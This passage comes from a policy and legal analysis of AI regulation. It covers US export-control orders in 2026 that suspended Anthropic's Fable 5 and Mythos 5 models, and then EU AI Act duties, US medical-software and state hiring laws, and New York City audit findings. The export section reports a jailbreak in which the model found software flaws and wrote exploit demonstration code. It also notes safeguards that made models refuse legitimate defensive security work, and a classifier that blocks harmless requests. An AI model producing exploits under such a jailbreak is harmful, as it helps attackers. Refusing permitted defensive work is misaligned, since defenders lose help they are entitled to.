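BIS is also a small agency for this job. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told a House committee that his enforcement officials had more cases than they could handle. He asked to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and officials abroad from 25 to 65. One recent indictment concerned a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

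Kessler also reported that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of the recent money comes from a few large settlements, such as $252 million from the equipment maker Applied Materials. Penalties of this size should make big American exporters more careful, but they probably do less to deter shell companies abroad, which have little to lose.

### The executive order of 2 June

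President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

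The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It could also work with the government to choose those partners, which would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public might wait longer than 30 days.

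The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But this disclaimer doesn't forbid an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vetted programme for cyber defenders.

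On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

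The order was a simple form of use-based oversight because it depended on who the user was. In practice, it became a ban on the models, and Americans lost access too.

The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

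The two sides disagree about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws were minor and already known. The company argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, nobody could release a new model. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in a statute.

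The public technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

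The government has not published its own analysis. Kessler told Congress that the order came from a risk evaluation, not from a phone call, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, was responsible for such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards might still leave too much risk, but the government would need to explain why these did.

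### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

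OpenAI announced a limited release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government had only requested this limit, but OpenAI must have known what had happened to its main competitor two weeks earlier. It agreed to the request and said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

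Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

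| From | Legal restriction | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Same, except for listed users of Mythos 5 | None | About 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | None | General public | Selected organisations, with expansion under discussion with the government |

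In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the new classifier made attackers' work only slightly harder, while the shutdown deprived defenders of the models for at least two weeks.

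### Whether a model is controlled technology

The June letter cited two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

Both powers require a controlled item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that "technology" in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The letter didn't say which other item Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed for. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier.

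Rozenshtein considers a model's weights (its parameters) the best fit for export law. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule before companies had to follow it. Controlling the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak, but not ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

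A model's answers could also count as technology. If Fable 5 told someone how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be the sort of information the law covers. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers. Under the letter, a Canadian would have needed a licence even to ask Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

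### Whether remote access is an export

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic and gets text back. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software remotely is not an export if they receive neither the technology nor the source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and cloud companies had relied on them for years.

Congress also seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the law already allowed this, though courts don't always give much weight to what a later Congress believed about an older law.

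For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether access "releases" the technology to them. BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Commerce's best reply is probably that users can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. But according to the Harvard essay, the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it. If sharing object code doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should.

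The government's position looks weak because a foreign student who can run a controlled machine without learning how it works is in much the same situation as a foreign user of Fable 5. People can use a powerful AI model from anywhere, and it can do harm directly. These may be good policy reasons to treat it differently from a machine, but they are reasons to change the law.

### A worldwide bar based on named countries

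The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The June letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and to all uses. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services would want a model with these capabilities, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this basis unprecedented.

Commerce could argue that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, but nationality was a poor test for the risk of diversion. The regulation covers that risk as well as direct sales. The Mayrow case shows how a buyer can hide behind a company in a third country, and it is even easier to disguise where an internet user is. But the order barred a British engineer at Anthropic's headquarters. If Anthropic had managed to keep the models on for Americans, a Russian intelligence officer could still have used them through an American accomplice's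 account.

Two Democrats and two Republicans also questioned the process in a U.S. House of Representatives letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding and whether Commerce had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard.

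In July, Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters don't need one. That may be true under the military-intelligence rule, but his answer doesn't settle whether Commerce could skip the separate procedure for emerging technologies.

Other laws might not have worked better. The president can restrict some cloud services under the emergency law behind most American sanctions, as sanctions on Russia already do. But that law protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

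### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and said its contract gave it the right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

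Commerce withdrew the order a week later, apparently before the court had ruled on it, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. It is unclear how the case ended. American courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer applies. Legion could have argued that the case should continue because Commerce had kept the right to impose the same restriction again, an argument that sometimes persuades judges. Without a ruling, the government can still threaten other developers with the same power, and neither they nor their customers can be sure it is legal.

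### Who chooses the trusted partners

Before the summer of 2026, AI companies decided which organisations got early or less restricted access to their models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report of 17 July in which two people familiar with the matter said the administration now dictated who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval for their lists of partners.

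The White House said participation was voluntary, which accurately describes the executive order. But a few days earlier, a congressman had asked Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path set out in the order. A company that has heard this will probably not feel free to refuse, even though no law requires it to take part.

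Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler presented the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Kessler expected more rules on releases of frontier models, but didn't think more regulation necessarily meant more security. There is a reasonable case for acting before writing a regulation, because a model can spread to millions of users within days and a regulation can take more than a year to write. If the government believed that Fable 5 could help foreign spies attack American networks, it couldn't wait for public comments.

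On 3 August 2026, five Democratic U.S. senators accepted that there might have been a real security concern, but called the government's approach ad hoc and unpredictable. They asked which legal powers the government would use, how a company could appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked how the government recorded model changes that officials had requested informally.

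The senators worried mainly that customers would switch to Chinese models if Washington could turn off American ones without warning. As evidence, they noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the June order, though this reflects what some investors expected and doesn't establish that customers switched. They also mentioned a company whose network OpenAI's models had broken into during a test in July. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American models made them refuse too much of the work. This is better evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders, although these restrictions were companies' safeguards rather than government orders.

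### The unpublished framework

The framework for voluntary review was due at the start of August. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear how reviews would work, what would count as a frontier model and how voluntary the arrangement would be. The White House finalised the framework in August and went over it with staff from large technology companies on 4 August. CBS News (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

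*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it. One practical argument for this exemption is that open models were less capable than the best American ones. Another is that a Chinese developer would be unlikely to send its model to the NSA for review. The exemption also spares small developers a process designed for large companies.

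But review before release matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them. Commerce could reverse its order on Fable 5, and Anthropic could add a classifier, only because the model was on servers Anthropic controlled. If an open model with the capability that worried officials in June were released, the government could not limit it to trusted partners or suspend access. The exemption will therefore become harder to justify as open models improve.

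Secrecy also favors companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A large developer that knows what the reviewers want can plan a release around a 30-day review, while a smaller competitor approaching the same threshold has to guess what they want.

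Organisations that want to become trusted partners face similar uncertainty. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America. A security company with early access, for example, can find flaws that its competitors can't yet look for. Officials who choose members without public criteria can therefore favour one business over another, even unintentionally.

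In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the evaluations. It also proposed that NIST, the government's standards institute, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

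Outside assessment would take time and money, though the federation considered this manageable because the research centres already work for the Defense Department. Criteria based on function would also suit the order's stated purpose better than a private list, since a rural hospital or local water company could see whether it qualified. But published criteria would also help dishonest applicants, as the NRC's public guidance did. Someone would still have to check that the hospital was real and that the people using its account worked there.

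## Legal duties on organisations that deploy AI in high-risk uses

The 2026 export orders restricted who could use a model. Most AI laws about use instead set out what an organisation must do when it uses AI to help decide whom to hire, insure or lend to. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, requires some openness elsewhere, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and leaves most other uses alone.

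### Banned practices

The EU AI Act's eight bans have applied since February 2025. They include bans on selling or using AI for social scoring, for building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and for predicting from personality or profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this ban as covering recruitment, so a company can't score candidates' enthusiasm from their faces in a video interview.

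The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks these bans only by using a system for that purpose. A provider can break them without any such purpose if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images without significant technical modification. Selling an image generator may therefore be illegal even if customers can lawfully use it for other pictures. This division is sensible because usually only the provider can build a filter.

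### High-risk uses and intended purpose

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because of how it is used. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists eight areas in which a use can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

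The AI Act assesses a system by its "intended purpose", the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Chemical Weapons Convention also makes legality depend on purpose, but it considers the holder's purpose, regardless of what the supplier intended. Because the AI Act starts with the provider's purpose, it needs a further rule, described below, for customers who choose a different one.

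The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment*, a page of examples from the Commission's help service, shows how finely the Act divides uses of similar technology:

| What the system does | Status |
|---|---|
| Helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use |
| Schedules interviews | Listed area, but exempt |
| Sorts information from CVs into a searchable database | Listed area, but exempt |
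| Ranks candidates for a recruiter | High-risk |

The exemptions cover limited tasks, such as narrow procedural ones, that don't materially influence a decision. They never apply to systems that profile people. A ranking tool stays high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but the 2026 amendments reduced the information they have to register. A provider that wrongly exempts its product may therefore go unnoticed until somebody complains.

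### What deployers have to do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the main duties of an organisation that deploys a high-risk system. The organisation must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

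The deployer also has to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so proven discrimination by a hiring tool could count. The deployer must keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

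Before using a high-risk system on workers, employers must tell the workers and their representatives. Organisations must also tell people, including job applicants, if a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the list of these deployers, which includes public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, how often, whom it could affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if something goes wrong.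 An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this, even when its hiring tool affects thousands of people, but it will often need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. That assessment covers some of the same points.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that national authorities may require stricter scrutiny than the assessment provides before a public body deploys a system, but can't add to the duties of providers, which the Act fully harmonises.

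Organisations that breach the deployer duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the omnibus postponed them.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original eight bans |
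| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, including deployer duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

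Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Providers of language model products will probably benefit less from this grace period than lift makers, because language model products change more often, but the Act leaves room for argument about which changes are significant.

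### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a Belgian furniture retailer receives 600 applications for ten jobs in 2028. Its recruiters paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants. The chatbot's provider sells it for writing, research and programming, and has never mentioned hiring.

The retailer has given a general-purpose system a new purpose that is on the high-risk list. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so the retailer has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. It would be only a deployer if it had bought a ranking product. As a provider, it must run a risk management system, write technical documentation, show that the system is accurate and secure, and register the system. It must also carry out a conformity assessment,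 which for hiring systems is a self-assessment.

The chatbot company stops being the provider of that particular system, but normally has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes providing enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its usage policy might be enough.

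| Arrangement | Provider of the hiring system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer buys a ranking product that a start-up built on another company's model | Start-up | Retailer |
| Chatbot company advertises its chatbot for ranking applicants | Chatbot company | Retailer |
| Retailer repurposes a general chatbot | Retailer | Retailer |

The opt-out gives chatbot companies an obvious reason to formally forbid hiring uses, whether or not they try to prevent them. The retailer would then be responsible for a system whose training data it has never seen, with no right to help from the company that made it, so it probably could not comply. The rule may still do some good if it frightens the retailer into buying a product designed for hiring, but a small firm that has never heard of Article 25 will keep using the chatbot.

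The start-up has more protection in the first arrangement, because the model's developer must agree with it in writing on what information and technical access the developer will supply. The omnibus explicitly added AI models to this rule and introduced fines for breaking it. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The rule seems hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer can't easily sign an agreement with everyone who downloads a file.

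It is also unclear when using a chatbot amounts to changing its purpose. A written company policy of using it to rank every applicant surely does, but a recruiter who once asks it to compare two CVs is a harder case. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

The retailer's duties as deployer are the same whichever arrangement it chooses. It has to put a trained recruiter in charge of the system, tell applicants that it uses the system, and keep the logs it controls. With a hosted chatbot, the provider may hold most of the logs. If the recruiter notices that the system keeps ranking women with career breaks near the bottom, the retailer should stop using it and report the problem.

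Problems with the ranking are hard to notice because a recruiter who reads only the top 40 applications will not see good candidates the chatbot ranked 300th. Reading all 600 for three minutes each would take 30 hours, which is the work the ranking is meant to avoid. The retailer could instead compare results for men and women across all the applications, or have someone read a random sample from the bottom. The Act's duties to oversee and monitor are general, so the choice of check depends on the retailer and the provider's instructions.

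Supervision is also divided. The Commission's AI Office would supervise the chatbot company if the company advertised its product for hiring and built both the chatbot and the underlying model. A national authority would supervise the retailer.

### Why models with no single purpose fit badly

The Act's scheme works best for software that does one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains this by how developers test such software. A company that builds a model to predict loan defaults can set aside past loans whose outcomes it knows and check the model's predictions against them. The test has a clear target and covers the kinds of cases the model will be used on, and another examiner can repeat it and get the same result.

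A language model's developer has no such list of right answers for everything customers might ask. It can run general tests of reasoning or bias, but these are weak evidence of how the model will rank furniture salespeople. The ranking will depend on the recruiter's instructions and any further training, and its effect will depend on how much the recruiter trusts it. The retailer knows these details but may not know how to test the model.

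The scheme also depends on being able to tell the parties apart. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real supply chains are far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. Wang and colleagues point to companies that retrain or adapt someone else's model before a third company builds it into a product. If the finished system discriminates, a court may be unable to separate the original model's contribution from that of the later changes, whereas an engineer can usually remove a car's brake and examine it.

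They conclude that lawmakers should mostly regulate applications and their consequences. But they accept rules based on a model's technical properties if rules on use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. The European Union had already partly taken this approach.

### Separate duties for general-purpose models

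The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still working on their positions. A provider could now reach millions of people with a model that had no stated high-risk purpose. Under the original proposal, most of the responsibility for such a model would have fallen on the businesses using it.

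EU governments first suggested extending high-risk duties to some general-purpose systems. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and favoured codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Negotiators settled on two levels of duty in December 2023.

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Providers of models with systemic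 risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The AI Act therefore combines use-based and model-based oversight. In the hiring example, the model's developer must describe the model's abilities and limits to the start-up, which helps the start-up meet its own duties. The separate systemic risk rules cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, where the user is very unlikely to assign human oversight or keep logs for the authorities.

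Model providers can follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, but it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that an official standard would. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The proposal to bind models to stated purposes

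The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to go further. Their paper *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) starts from purpose limitation, a principle of European privacy law. Under this principle, an organisation that collects personal data must state a specific purpose and generally can't use the data later for an incompatible one.

This protection can disappear when somebody trains a model on personal data. For example, researchers might record psychiatric patients' voices with their consent and train a model that detects depression from speech. An insurer or employer that obtains the model could then use it on people outside the study. If the model contains no personal data, privacy law may not restrict its transfer, even though it would restrict transfer of the recordings.

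Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose extending purpose limitation to trained models. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose beforehand, and that purpose would also bind anyone who later acquired the model. A model trained for psychiatric research could not become a hiring tool. The AI Act would allow some such changes if the new user took on a provider's duties. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to prevent these changes because they think the ability to make predictions about millions of people is a form of power that society should control before anyone abuses it.

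The proposal is strongest for models like the one in the example. That model has a clear original purpose, patients gave their data for that purpose, and reuse could seriously harm them and others. A hospital could also write the limit into its contracts and check who receives the model.

Purpose limits are much harder to apply to general-purpose models. If a developer may state a model's purpose as "assisting users with language tasks", the limit forbids almost nothing. Requiring a narrow purpose would in effect ban general-purpose models, along with many harmless uses. The people who wrote the web pages in the training data also had no common purpose that could carry over to the model.

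The rule would also block useful changes of purpose. Researchers often adapt models trained on everyday photographs to find tumours, which saves data and computing. A regulator could approve compatible purposes case by case, but it would soon have to decide how narrowly to define a "use", as EU chemicals regulators do. Once a developer has published a model's weights openly, it can restrict the model to its stated purpose only through the licence.

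The legal gap may also be smaller than it appears. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract patients' data from the model, privacy law would still apply. On balance, purpose limits seem worthwhile for models trained on sensitive data for one job, but a poor way to govern chatbots.

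### Medical software in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but some of its sector regulators have regulated products by their intended purpose for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. It judges intent from the company's labels, advertisements and other statements. A program that measures moles in photographs might be a medical device if the company says it detects melanoma, but not if the company sells it for keeping a photo diary.

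Most AI medical devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. New kinds of device need more evidence, and the riskiest generally need clinical trials. Because AI software changes often, a maker can ask the FDA to approve, along with the device, a plan that says what the maker may alter later and how it will test each change. This is a good way to handle late design changes like those to Boeing's MCAS.

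In 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals from medical device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, FDA guidance widened the range of such software that the agency doesn't plan to regulate. A language model can list the guidelines and symptoms behind its advice, but the list may not reflect how it reached that advice, so a doctor who checks it could be falsely reassured.

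The FDA puts most duties on manufacturers. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices, normally within ten working days, but the agency doesn't generally control how doctors practise. If a doctor describes a patient's symptoms to an ordinary chatbot, no manufacturer has claimed a medical purpose, so the FDA has little role. The main controls are the doctor's licensing board and the threat of a malpractice claim. EU law would more readily treat a hospital as a provider if it adopted the chatbot for diagnosis.

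### State laws on consequential decisions

Several states regulate decisions about jobs, homes, loans and similar matters. They disagree about whether a deployer should have to do anything before someone complains.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required deployers of high-risk AI systems to run risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on informing people. Deployers must tell them that automated technology is involved and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the technology's role and let them correct their data and ask for human review.

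Rules from California's privacy agency start on the same date. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must give notice beforehand and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a recruiter knows how to interpret a ranking, actually reviews it and has the authority to reject it, although the same ranking would still be high-risk in the EU.

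Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and has barred them from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Texas dropped HB 1709, which would have required plans and assessments, and passed a much lighter law that also took effect in January 2026. It forbids using AI with intent to discriminate, and a discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove a violation. This difference matters for a company that uses a chatbot to rank applicants, because the rankings can disadvantage women even though companies rarely instruct a chatbot to reject them.

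These laws are too new to have produced good evidence on compliance. New York City's older law on hiring algorithms has produced some.

### Compliance in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

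The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although publishing it would give rejected candidates useful evidence for a discrimination claim.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Under 5 percent of the employers had a report that the investigators could find, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the companies knows how many used tools that the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 90 percent compliance with the audit requirement if 20 employers used such tools, and 9 percent if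 200 did.

The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an empty web page could mean that an employer was breaking the law, had no such tool or had decided that its tool fell outside the definition. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the definition covers their tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule people. An employer can say that its recruiters consider the score along with everything else, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this.

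The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

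This is stronger evidence than the low number of complaints. Rejected applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, and they are least likely to know about it when the company has broken the notice rule. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore tend to miss the worst offenders. The 17 cases were only potential violations, but a gap that large suggests the department wasn't looking hard enough.

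### From hiring tools to language models

Employers that use language models to score or rank candidates have the same reasons to keep quiet about it as employers in New York, and the same freedom to say that a person made the real decision. The EU has closed part of this gap by treating ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can override them. But it still depends on companies to recognise that their use is on the high-risk list, and a recruiter with a chatbot account may not think of it as a hiring system.

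An annual audit is also less informative about a chatbot than about a fixed scoring program. An auditor may test the chatbot in January, but by March the provider may have updated the model and a recruiter may have added an instruction asking for "energetic" candidates. For the audit to stay relevant, an employer would have to keep the instructions unchanged, record the model version and repeat the test after important changes, much as an FDA change plan requires.

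Neither New York study measured whether audits reduced discrimination, and neither tested a language model. They also can't show that use-based rules are bound to fail, because the New York law had small fines, a narrow definition of what it covered, and an enforcement agency that mostly waited for complaints. A law with regular inspections might do much better. But the New York law applied to established companies that advertise their vacancies and can be fined, which should make them easier to supervise than an anonymous person asking a chatbot to write ransomware.

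## Verified access to restricted model capabilities

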